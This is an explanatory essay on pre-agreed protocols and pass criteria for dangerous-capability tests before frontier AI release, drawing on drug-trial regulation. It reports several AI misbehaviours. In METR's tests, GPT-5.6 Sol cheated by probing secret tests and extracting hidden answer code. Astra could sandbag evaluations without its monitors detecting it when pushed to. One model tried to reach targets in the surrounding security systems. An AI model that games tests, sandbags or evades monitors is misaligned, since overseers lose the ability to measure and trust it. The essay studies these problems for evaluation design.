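The earlier hacking example specified ten attempts at each of 40 networks, but did not define what counts as breaking into one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass@k, the main statistic that UK AISI reports from tests before release. It is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every network. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

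1 − (1 − 0.10)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

so the tester should expect it to break into about 26 of the 40 networks at least once. If the tester instead counted the average success rate, the model would get credit for 4 networks. Under the invented criteria from earlier, a score of 26 would mean holding the model back, and a score of 4 would mean releasing it with ordinary safeguards. One success may be all that a patient attacker needs, which favours pass@k for this purpose. A company hiring a model to check its own defences might care more about the average.

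The tasks also have to cover the abilities that matter. UK AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. If a developer and tester agreed to test a model only on networks with known weaknesses, they would learn little about whether it can discover unknown ones.

Human baselines help the tester interpret the score. If the model breaks into 12 networks, it matters whether a professional would manage 10 or 35 in the same time. UK AISI lists several choices that affect the comparison, including whether participants may use the internet, how long they get and whether they have any reason to try hard. The institute also uses other leading models as baselines, which is cheaper, though a comparison with last year's model shows only whether the new one is better or worse.

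The statistical plan has to cover several problems familiar from drug trials. Data might be missing because a server crashed, much as trial data are missing when a patient drops out. The tester might also run several checkpoints and report the most convenient result, which is a form of the repeated looks problem in trials. Ten attempts at one network are less informative than one attempt at each of ten networks, so the tester can't treat 400 attempts as 400 independent observations. The number of tasks the test needs depends on where the parties set the pass criterion.

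An AI protocol could separate harmless changes during testing from major ones, as an SPA agreement does. The tester might restart a crashed server without asking, but need the developer's consent to replace a network. If a fault in the harness turned out to have stopped the model from using one of its tools, the tester should fix it and rerun every affected attempt, including the successful ones, because rerunning only the failures would raise the score by chance.

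### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. All three came from one set of test runs, in which the model was given more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

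GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, by which METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness.

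Its estimates depended on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | METR gave no interval |

An invented example shows why the results fall in this order. A model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, cheats in five and fails in three. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a success rate of 2 in 10, or 20%. Discarding them gives 2 in 5, or 40%, and counting them as successes gives 7 in 10, or 70%. The gap was much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol because the time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

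If METR had applied a release limit of 24 hours (another invented number), the model would have passed under the first rule and failed under the other two. A developer that had seen the estimates would have good reason to argue for the first rule, and a worried tester could make a reasonable case for the third. Transformer noted that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

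The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. Counting cheating as failure suits a test of how much programming work the model can do honestly. It is less suitable for a hacking test, where finding hidden files may be the ability the tester wants to measure. The parties could agree to count a break-in through an unplanned route as a success if it required real hacking skill, and as a failure if the answer was in an unprotected file. They should also agree on the exact wording of the instructions, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

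But agreeing on a scoring rule beforehand would have solved only part of METR's problem. METR already had a standard rule, which gave 11.3 hours, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and could not fully automate AI research, rested partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A pre-agreed protocol would therefore need to specify what happens if the result is unusable. If cheating exceeded an agreed rate, the protocol might require the tester to repair the tasks and repeat the test, or allow it to use other evidence that both sides had named in advance.

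### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

The second case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reported the model's best score as 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

ARC Prize's two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record becomes too long, the adapter replaces the older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

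The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize reported all of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points on the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, on the Standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

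A developer may dispute a harness after seeing the score, as OpenAI did in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI's staff. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its settings were fairer because its own products use them.

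ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same basic interface, which makes comparisons fair. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

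For a release decision, the tester should normally want the stronger harness, since customers and attackers will not limit themselves to a basic one. In July, OpenAI wanted its model to look good at puzzles and objected to a harness that held it back. In a test of hacking, a developer would want a low score, so it could defend the same basic harness as the neutral industry standard and object to anything more powerful. An agreement made before either side has seen a score would make it harder for developers to switch arguments in this way.

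ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much can depend on the definition of a human baseline. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. The figures are compatible because the score depends on how many actions players take as well as whether they solve the games. For each level, ARC Prize based its comparison on the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. A criterion such as "below human level" would be ambiguous unless the parties also specified which humans they meant.

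### What testers standardise and what they leave open

UK AISI already fixes much of its method before it gets access to a model. In 2024 it described a practice it called preregistration, in which staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report in advance. They specify the risk they are investigating and the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis. They also set guidelines for elicitation, but leave the final prompts, tool set-up and model settings until they can experiment with the model.

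The institute's elicitation protocol of 2025 kept roughly the same division. It set standard requirements for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a defined type of analysis, and it required staff to report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. It treated the more intuitive parts of the work, which it called "part science, part craft", as evolving norms. On 18 June 2026 UK AISI announced that it was publicly releasing parts of its evaluation software, so a developer and a tester could at least start from the same code.

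*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between producing a model's answers and judging them. It is a joint document of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Evaluators who adjust them should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

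A pre-agreed protocol could follow that distinction by fixing the scoring rules but only the procedure for choosing prompts. The scoring rules may still need some flexibility, since the International Network accepts that evaluators sometimes have to revise the marking guide for open-ended questions after seeing early answers. The tester could make any such changes using practice tasks, before opening the scored ones.

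The guidance is less complete on the tests that would matter most for release. It excludes attempts to defeat safeguards and tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks), although many of its practices also apply to testing agents. A separate draft from CAISI covers some of what it leaves out. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice asking for comments on that draft, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network's members agreed that evaluators should define their objectives before testing. They had not settled how to test complete AI systems or how flexible a common report template should be.

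The Frontier Model Forum objects more directly to fixing the test in advance, arguing that adversarial testers, who imitate attackers, can find weaknesses that "prescribed testing based on a priori agreement might miss". A tester limited to an agreed list of attacks would imitate an attacker poorly. The parties could respond by reserving part of the test period for open-ended work. They could agree on its length, the tester's access and how the tester will report findings, but would have to leave the choice of attacks to the tester.

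UK AISI's tiered testing is one way to connect the two kinds of work. It starts with quick automated tests and moves to more intensive ones, including expert attacks and studies of human users, if the early results are concerning or surprising. In a drug trial, this would be an adaptive design, and the FDA expects the sponsor to justify in advance the rules for adapting it. An AI protocol would have to replace "concerning or surprising" with a particular result that triggers the next tier.

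### When to sign

The migraine sponsor finished developing its tablet before it asked for an SPA. A developer would sign a pre-agreed protocol while the model was still changing. Three dates are possible, and they differ mainly in what each side knows:

| Date of signing | What the developer knows | What the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The planned size, data and computation, the results of earlier models, and a forecast | Its own results from earlier models and whatever the developer discloses |
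| Before post-training | How the pretrained model performs, and how it plans to specialise it | The same limited information, unless the developer shares checkpoint results |
| Before the final checkpoint | The likely result of many of the tests | Possibly its own early results, if it has had access |

Signing before pretraining gives the developer the least opportunity to choose a test it knows it will pass, and gives the tester the most time to build tasks. But both sides may badly misjudge how capable the model will be. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. A tester who had designed a test around the first of these models might well have chosen tasks far too easy for the third.

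By the start of post-training, the developer knows how well pretraining worked, which removes a large source of uncertainty. But neither side can yet be sure how the model will score on multi-step hacking, because that depends on abilities that post-training may add or strengthen, such as using tools and recovering from mistakes.

An agreement signed just before the final checkpoint would fit the model best, because the parties would know which tools it can use and roughly how much computation it needs. By then, however, the developer may already have run similar tests. Suppose a late checkpoint has broken into 14 of the 40 networks, and the parties are still negotiating the limit above which the developer must hold the model back. The developer proposes 15 and the tester proposes 10. If only the developer knows about the 14, the tester may accept 15 as reasonable without realising that the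 model will then probably not be held back. A tester who also knew about the 14 could insist on 13.

Drug sponsors also have phase 2 results when they negotiate a phase 3 protocol. But they discuss those results with the FDA, and a phase 3 trial recruits new patients, who may respond differently. A late checkpoint is nearly the same model as the one the developer will release. If the developer has already run it on similar tasks, they may learn little from the agreed test.

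The developer should therefore have to disclose its checkpoint results before signing, whichever date the parties choose. The agreement could make concealing a test result grounds for withdrawal, much as the FDA does with omitted facts. The developer would still have some advantage even after disclosure, because it knows its own model better and may have tried things it did not record as tests.

The parties could also sign the protocol in two steps. Before post-training, they would fix the task domains, scoring rules and pass criteria, because these are the terms a developer with inside knowledge could most easily skew in its favour. Shortly before the final checkpoint, they would settle the harness and computation budget under rules set in the first agreement. One such rule could require the harness to be at least as capable as the one in the developer's own products. UK AISI similarly approves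 the scoring in advance and chooses the final prompts later.

A developer and tester could agree that one protocol will cover later versions of a model, provided that the developer reports what has changed and the tester confirms that the change is minor. METR did something similar with OpenAI's models. It concluded from its evaluation of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks, such as automating AI research. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it a low-risk increment with no critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or the means available to it.

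## What result would clear a model for release

The sponsor of a phase 3 trial needs data strong enough to reject the assumption that the drug does nothing. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually starts by assuming that the model lacks the capability, and the developer hopes the results won't contradict this, so weak testing favours the developer.

The more serious error is also different in a hacking test. The migraine sponsor accepted a 5% chance of a false success and a 10% chance of missing a real benefit. The FDA worries most about a false success, since it could put a useless drug on the market. In a hacking test, missing a real ability endangers the public more than a false alarm does. The tester should first decide how large a risk of missing a real ability it will accept, and then how often it is willing to hold back a harmless model.

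Drug regulation already has a design for showing that something is absent, the non-inferiority trial, in which the sponsor tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The sponsor has to name the largest acceptable difference beforehand, and the data must then rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference in a small trial is not enough. A pass criterion for AI could likewise state a limit on the model's success rate and require the results to rule out a higher one.

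A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. The finding does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to. If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires testers to either overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

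### How many runs a pass criterion needs

Suppose a tester runs a simulated attack ten times, and the model passes if it completes the attack at most once (the criteria here are invented). If the model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of passing is

(1 − p)<sup>10</sup> + 10p(1 − p)<sup>9</sup>

The first term is the chance of no completions and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, the terms are 0.599 and 0.315, so it passes about 91% of the time. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, they are 0.028 and 0.121, so it still passes about 15% of the time.

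Allowing three completions in 30 runs keeps the permitted share at a tenth but separates the two models much better:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with at most 1 of 10 | Chance of passing with at most 3 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 74% | 65% |
| 20% | 38% | 12% |
| 30% | 15% | 1% |

Even if a model fails every run, a short test can't rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails all *n* runs, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and 30 failures with a rate of up to about 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the tester would need about 300 runs without a success. If the ten-run test allowed one completion, a model that passed with one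 could have a true success rate as high as 39%.

The parties could avoid this problem by writing the upper bound into the criterion. Suppose they agree that a model passes only if the results rule out a success rate of 20% or more, at 95% confidence. Several tests would satisfy that condition:

| Pass criterion | Chance that a model with a 20% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate passes |
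|---|---|---|
| No completions in 14 runs | 4% | 49% |
| At most 1 in 22 | 5% | 70% |
| At most 2 in 30 | 4% | 81% |

All three tests protect the public about equally well, but the short one would hold back half of the models with a 5% success rate. This gives the developer a reason to ask for more runs, whereas the "at most 1 of 10" rule gave a developer with a dangerous model a reason to ask for fewer.

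These calculations do not determine where the parties should set the limit. Even a 5% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. The figures also apply only to the attack the tester simulated.

### Claude Mythos Preview on the cyber range

In April 2026 UK AISI published a result close to these invented numbers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported how Anthropic's model performed on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

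The model would have failed the ten-run test described above, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of its success rate. With 3 completions in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 30%, the model would have about a 15% chance of passing a repeat of the test, with one completion or none. At that rate, a developer allowed five attempts at the test would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. An agreement should therefore fix the total number of runs and count all of them.

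Counting only completed attacks also discards useful information. Mythos Preview finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack, so it would have passed despite getting halfway. The parties could add a second limit based on steps, such as the point at which the model first gains control of an important server.

Mythos Preview's failure on another range, "Cooling Tower", was even harder to interpret. This range simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. UK AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A criterion that cleared any model unable to finish Cooling Tower could therefore clear one that is good at attacking industrial systems but gets stuck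 before reaching them.

In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time if the checkpoints were equally capable. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive, because no model had finished that range before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change its estimates of frontier capabilities without a new release, which suggests that a pass should apply only to the checkpoint that was tested.

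The test could have understated or overstated the model's ability. UK AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off security alerts. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, poorly defended company networks that the attacker has already entered. It also expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and plans to build harder ones, so a pass criterion based on The Last Ones might be out of date before the model it was written for is finished.

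### Release, restricted release and hold

In the hacking example that introduced the pre-agreed protocol, the model's score could lead to ordinary release, release with restrictions, or a hold. A model can cross a severe threshold and still reach the public, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 2026.

The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk OpenAI tracks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

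On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was Critical, but it took precautions because it was uncertain. A tester worried about missing abilities would want the burden of proof to fall this way.

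OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that benchmark material had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

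OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The 2025 framework had called for halting development at the Critical level only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the company now judged its safeguards sufficient. It limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026) and planned to widen access for defensive work later.

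The decision therefore depended on a second set of results, about the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used known types of tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

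These results need pass criteria as much as the hacking scores do. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* does not give the refusal rate that would have been too low. Classifiers and monitoring may stop some of the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, so that figure may overstate what an attacker would get. A pre-agreed protocol could set a limit for the whole system. For example, it could require that a skilled team with two weeks and ordinary customer access fail to get a working attack on a hardened target.

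Restricted release has drawbacks for the developer and its customers. The monitoring OpenAI introduced adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Developers would still probably be more willing to sign an agreement that included a restricted option, because if crossing a threshold always meant refusal, a developer just above it would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

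OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Such a hold can end when the model's behaviour or its safeguards improve. A protocol should state what new evidence would end the hold, so that the developer knows what to work on next.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

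The Astra decision followed a written policy, but OpenAI wrote the policy, ran most of the tests and judged the results. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has since counted twelve. These policies already contain much of what a pass criterion needs. OpenAI, for example, sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score above one of these suggests that a model may have reached High or Critical.

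The final decision leaves more room for judgement. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, and may ask for deeper research. It then recommends whether to release the model, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The published evidence on Astra names one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these amounted to "many" critical systems, and it chose the cautious reading. Another company could read the same wording and conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold.

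OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Developers can rewrite these policies when a model gets close to a threshold. Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached Critical. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and its September announcement kept almost the same definition of Critical. There is no sign that OpenAI moved the threshold to let Astra through, but in July outsiders could not be sure that the rules would be the same in September. OpenAI can also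 revise its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, as its processes and the law change.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A model whose test results and safeguards would previously have required a pause might now proceed because of what another company had done.

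Developers have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Some early thresholds were guesses, and better tests or new attacks can show that a limit was too strict or too lax. A developer that had signed a pre-agreed protocol could still rewrite its general policy, but the new version would first apply to its next model. If it wanted the option to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, it would have to ask for that term before either side had seen a score.

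Companies have also proposed common thresholds. In October 2026 Anthropic was considering a proposal to block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The article described a confidential draft that Politico had obtained. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher bar, defining "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both definitions describe real-world harm but don't specify which test results would indicate it, such as how many completed attacks on a cyber range would correspond to $1 billion in damage.

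A later OpenAI proposal starts from the model instead. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a series of shared capability thresholds, with developers having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity early in training, so it would suit a threshold fixed in advance. But it is a very general measure, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking ability after post-training. The parties could use it to decide when to start testing, but it would be a poor criterion for release.

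Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included mandatory safety thresholds in the legislative outline he published on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The outline would also let the government block models it judged unsafe.

### Safety cases as an alternative to numerical criteria

A developer could instead present a safety case that covers the model, its safeguards and its intended use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

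*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might make about catastrophic risk. The developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that control measures would stop it. If the model could overcome those measures, the developer might argue that it can be trusted not to cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to believe.

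A safety case for the hacking example might start with the claim that releasing the model will not enable unskilled criminals to break into well-defended companies. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

- Without safeguards, the model completes at most 2 of 30 attacks on a defended range.
- Skilled testers with ordinary customer access cannot get past the safeguards within two weeks.
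- If an attacker does get past them, monitoring will detect the attack and close the account within an hour.

If the model completed five attacks, it would fail a purely numerical test. In a safety case, the developer could instead withdraw the first claim and rely more on the others, perhaps with stronger evidence. OpenAI did much the same with Astra. It could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability, so it relied on refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

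OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed applying the idea before a model is finished. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

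A safety case suits an unpredictable technology better than a single number does, but it gives a developer less certainty before training ends. A reviewer has to judge the whole argument at the end and may find it unconvincing for reasons nobody raised earlier. The developer also chooses which arguments to make and can keep looking for one that works.

The two approaches could work together. Before training ends, the parties could agree on the main claims, the tests that would support each one and the result each test must produce. The tester would still decide at the end whether the claims together justified release, much as the FDA keeps the final decision on a drug after an SPA agreement.

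### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that frontier AI does not yet meet several of the conditions that help FDA-style approval work for medicines. They do not claim that it never could, and *Certified Safe* cites their work while still recommending that governments seriously consider FDA-style approval for AI. Three of their objections apply directly to pass criteria.

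**The product is hard to define.** An approval has to apply to something identifiable, which for a medicine is mainly the molecule. The law helps to define the molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next, so regulators can combine data from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when the developer or another company fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. It is unclear how much change makes a new product, or whether a finding about one version applies to another, so an approval might cover too little or too much.

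This is less of a problem for a pre-agreed protocol than for a licensing law, because the parties can name a single file of weights, a set of safeguards and a form of access, without needing a definition that fits every model. But the objection still limits how long a pass should last, as the two Mythos Preview checkpoints suggest. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to fine-tune the model, so the tester should fine-tune it too and apply the pass criterion to the strongest version it can produce.

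**Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms.** Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements, and trials are often large enough to estimate how frequently it occurs. AI regulators may be able to list a harm but not say how likely it is, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. They may also face harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare searches for dangerous behaviour with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If regulators can neither list the harms nor estimate their likelihood, they cannot weigh risks against benefits as the FDA does.

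A pass criterion can avoid part of this objection. Testers can reasonably estimate from repeated runs how often a model completes a particular attack under particular conditions, without knowing the probability of a real catastrophe. But the parties must still choose the highest success rate they will accept. To defend a limit of 20% over 5%, they would need to know how success in the test environment relates to damage outside it.

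Medicine has a similar gap between what trials measure and what matters. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth, which stand in for illness and death. Experts still argue about these approvals, but researchers can compare tumour growth with later survival. Cyber ranges are also surrogates, but there is almost no record comparing their results with real outcomes. UK AISI plans to track how AI-assisted attacks and searches for flaws perform on real systems, which could gradually provide one. Until then, the parties should describe a limit of 20% as a negotiated precaution.

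The AI Now Institute also raised the harder problem of harms that no one has imagined. Such harms are a reason to limit a pass to the named capabilities and to keep the tester free to act on a danger the agreement does not cover.

**The risks may spread.** Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, and the FDA can take a drug off the market. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them, even if the developer never released the model. Developers in countries with weaker rules may also build similar systems. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international coordination matters much more for AI than for medicines, and that one country's approval system can provide only limited protection.

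This objection affects which pass criterion is right, but having one is still useful. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, so the parties might accept a somewhat higher risk of wrongly clearing it. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. A test with a 15% chance of clearing a model that has a 30% success rate would then be hard to defend, and doing 30 runs to reduce that chance to 1% would be little extra work. The number of users also matters, because at a 5% success rate, a thousand attempts at similar targets would produce about 50 break-ins.

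A release criterion does not prevent a model from being stolen during training, or bind a developer that never agrees to a test. Carpenter and Ezell rank enforcing testing rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk among the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI. Enforcement depends on a regulator's legal powers, so better statistics cannot solve that problem.

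## How much release time an agreement could save

A pre-agreed protocol can save only the time that a finished model would otherwise spend waiting for the tester. That wait consists of designing the test, getting access to the model, running the test, analysing the results, and arguing over what they mean.

### Which work can move

Test design is the easiest part to do early, because the tester can build the tasks while the new model is training and try them on an older model. When the new model arrives, the tester only has to check that the tasks are not far too easy for it.

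Some of the access work can also start early, although developers can't hand over the final version until it exists. Contracts, security checks and user accounts do not depend on the final weights, and the two sides can connect the test harness to an earlier checkpoint and fix any problems. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers typically arrange reliable access for testers and enough computing power before an assessment begins.

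The tester can't run the test or do most of the analysis until the model is finished. It can write the statistical code in advance, but its staff can't read the records of the model's attempts, or look for cheating, until the test has been run.

The parties can settle arguments over the results before the test only if they foresee them. They might still have to wait until after the test to settle a problem like the one METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

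### From 38 days to 22

All the durations in this example are invented:

| Work after training ends | Days without an agreement | Days with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | 10 | 0 |
| Getting access | 5 | 5 |
| Running the test | 12 | 12 |
| Analysing the results | 4 | 4 |
| Agreeing what they mean | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 22 |

Designing the test early saves ten days. Agreeing on the pass criteria early saves six of the seven days of argument, since both sides still need a day to confirm which criterion the result meets. Together, these save 16 days.

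The agreement would account for only part of the 16 days saved. A tester that knew the training schedule could design the test early without the developer's consent, much as UK AISI already does. That alone would cut the wait to 28 days, and the agreement would then save only six more.

The saving also depends on how long the developer's other work takes. If safeguards and launch preparations take 30 days after training, shortening the test from 38 days to 22 would bring the release forward by only eight days, because the developer still couldn't release the model before day 30. If the other work took 40 days, the agreement would save no release time.

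### How long tests take

The Frontier Model Forum gives approximate times for two kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already evaluated. It is mostly automated, takes days, and is often enough for a model that is behind the frontier or only slightly better than its predecessor. A bottleneck assessment examines whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skill for biological weapons. For a model near a threshold of concern, this takes between a few days and a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if early findings need more investigation.

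The Forum also describes threat simulations, which act out a large part of an attack and sometimes compare novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. It calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might run them periodically instead of for each release. The studies would then no longer add to the release delay, with or without an agreement.

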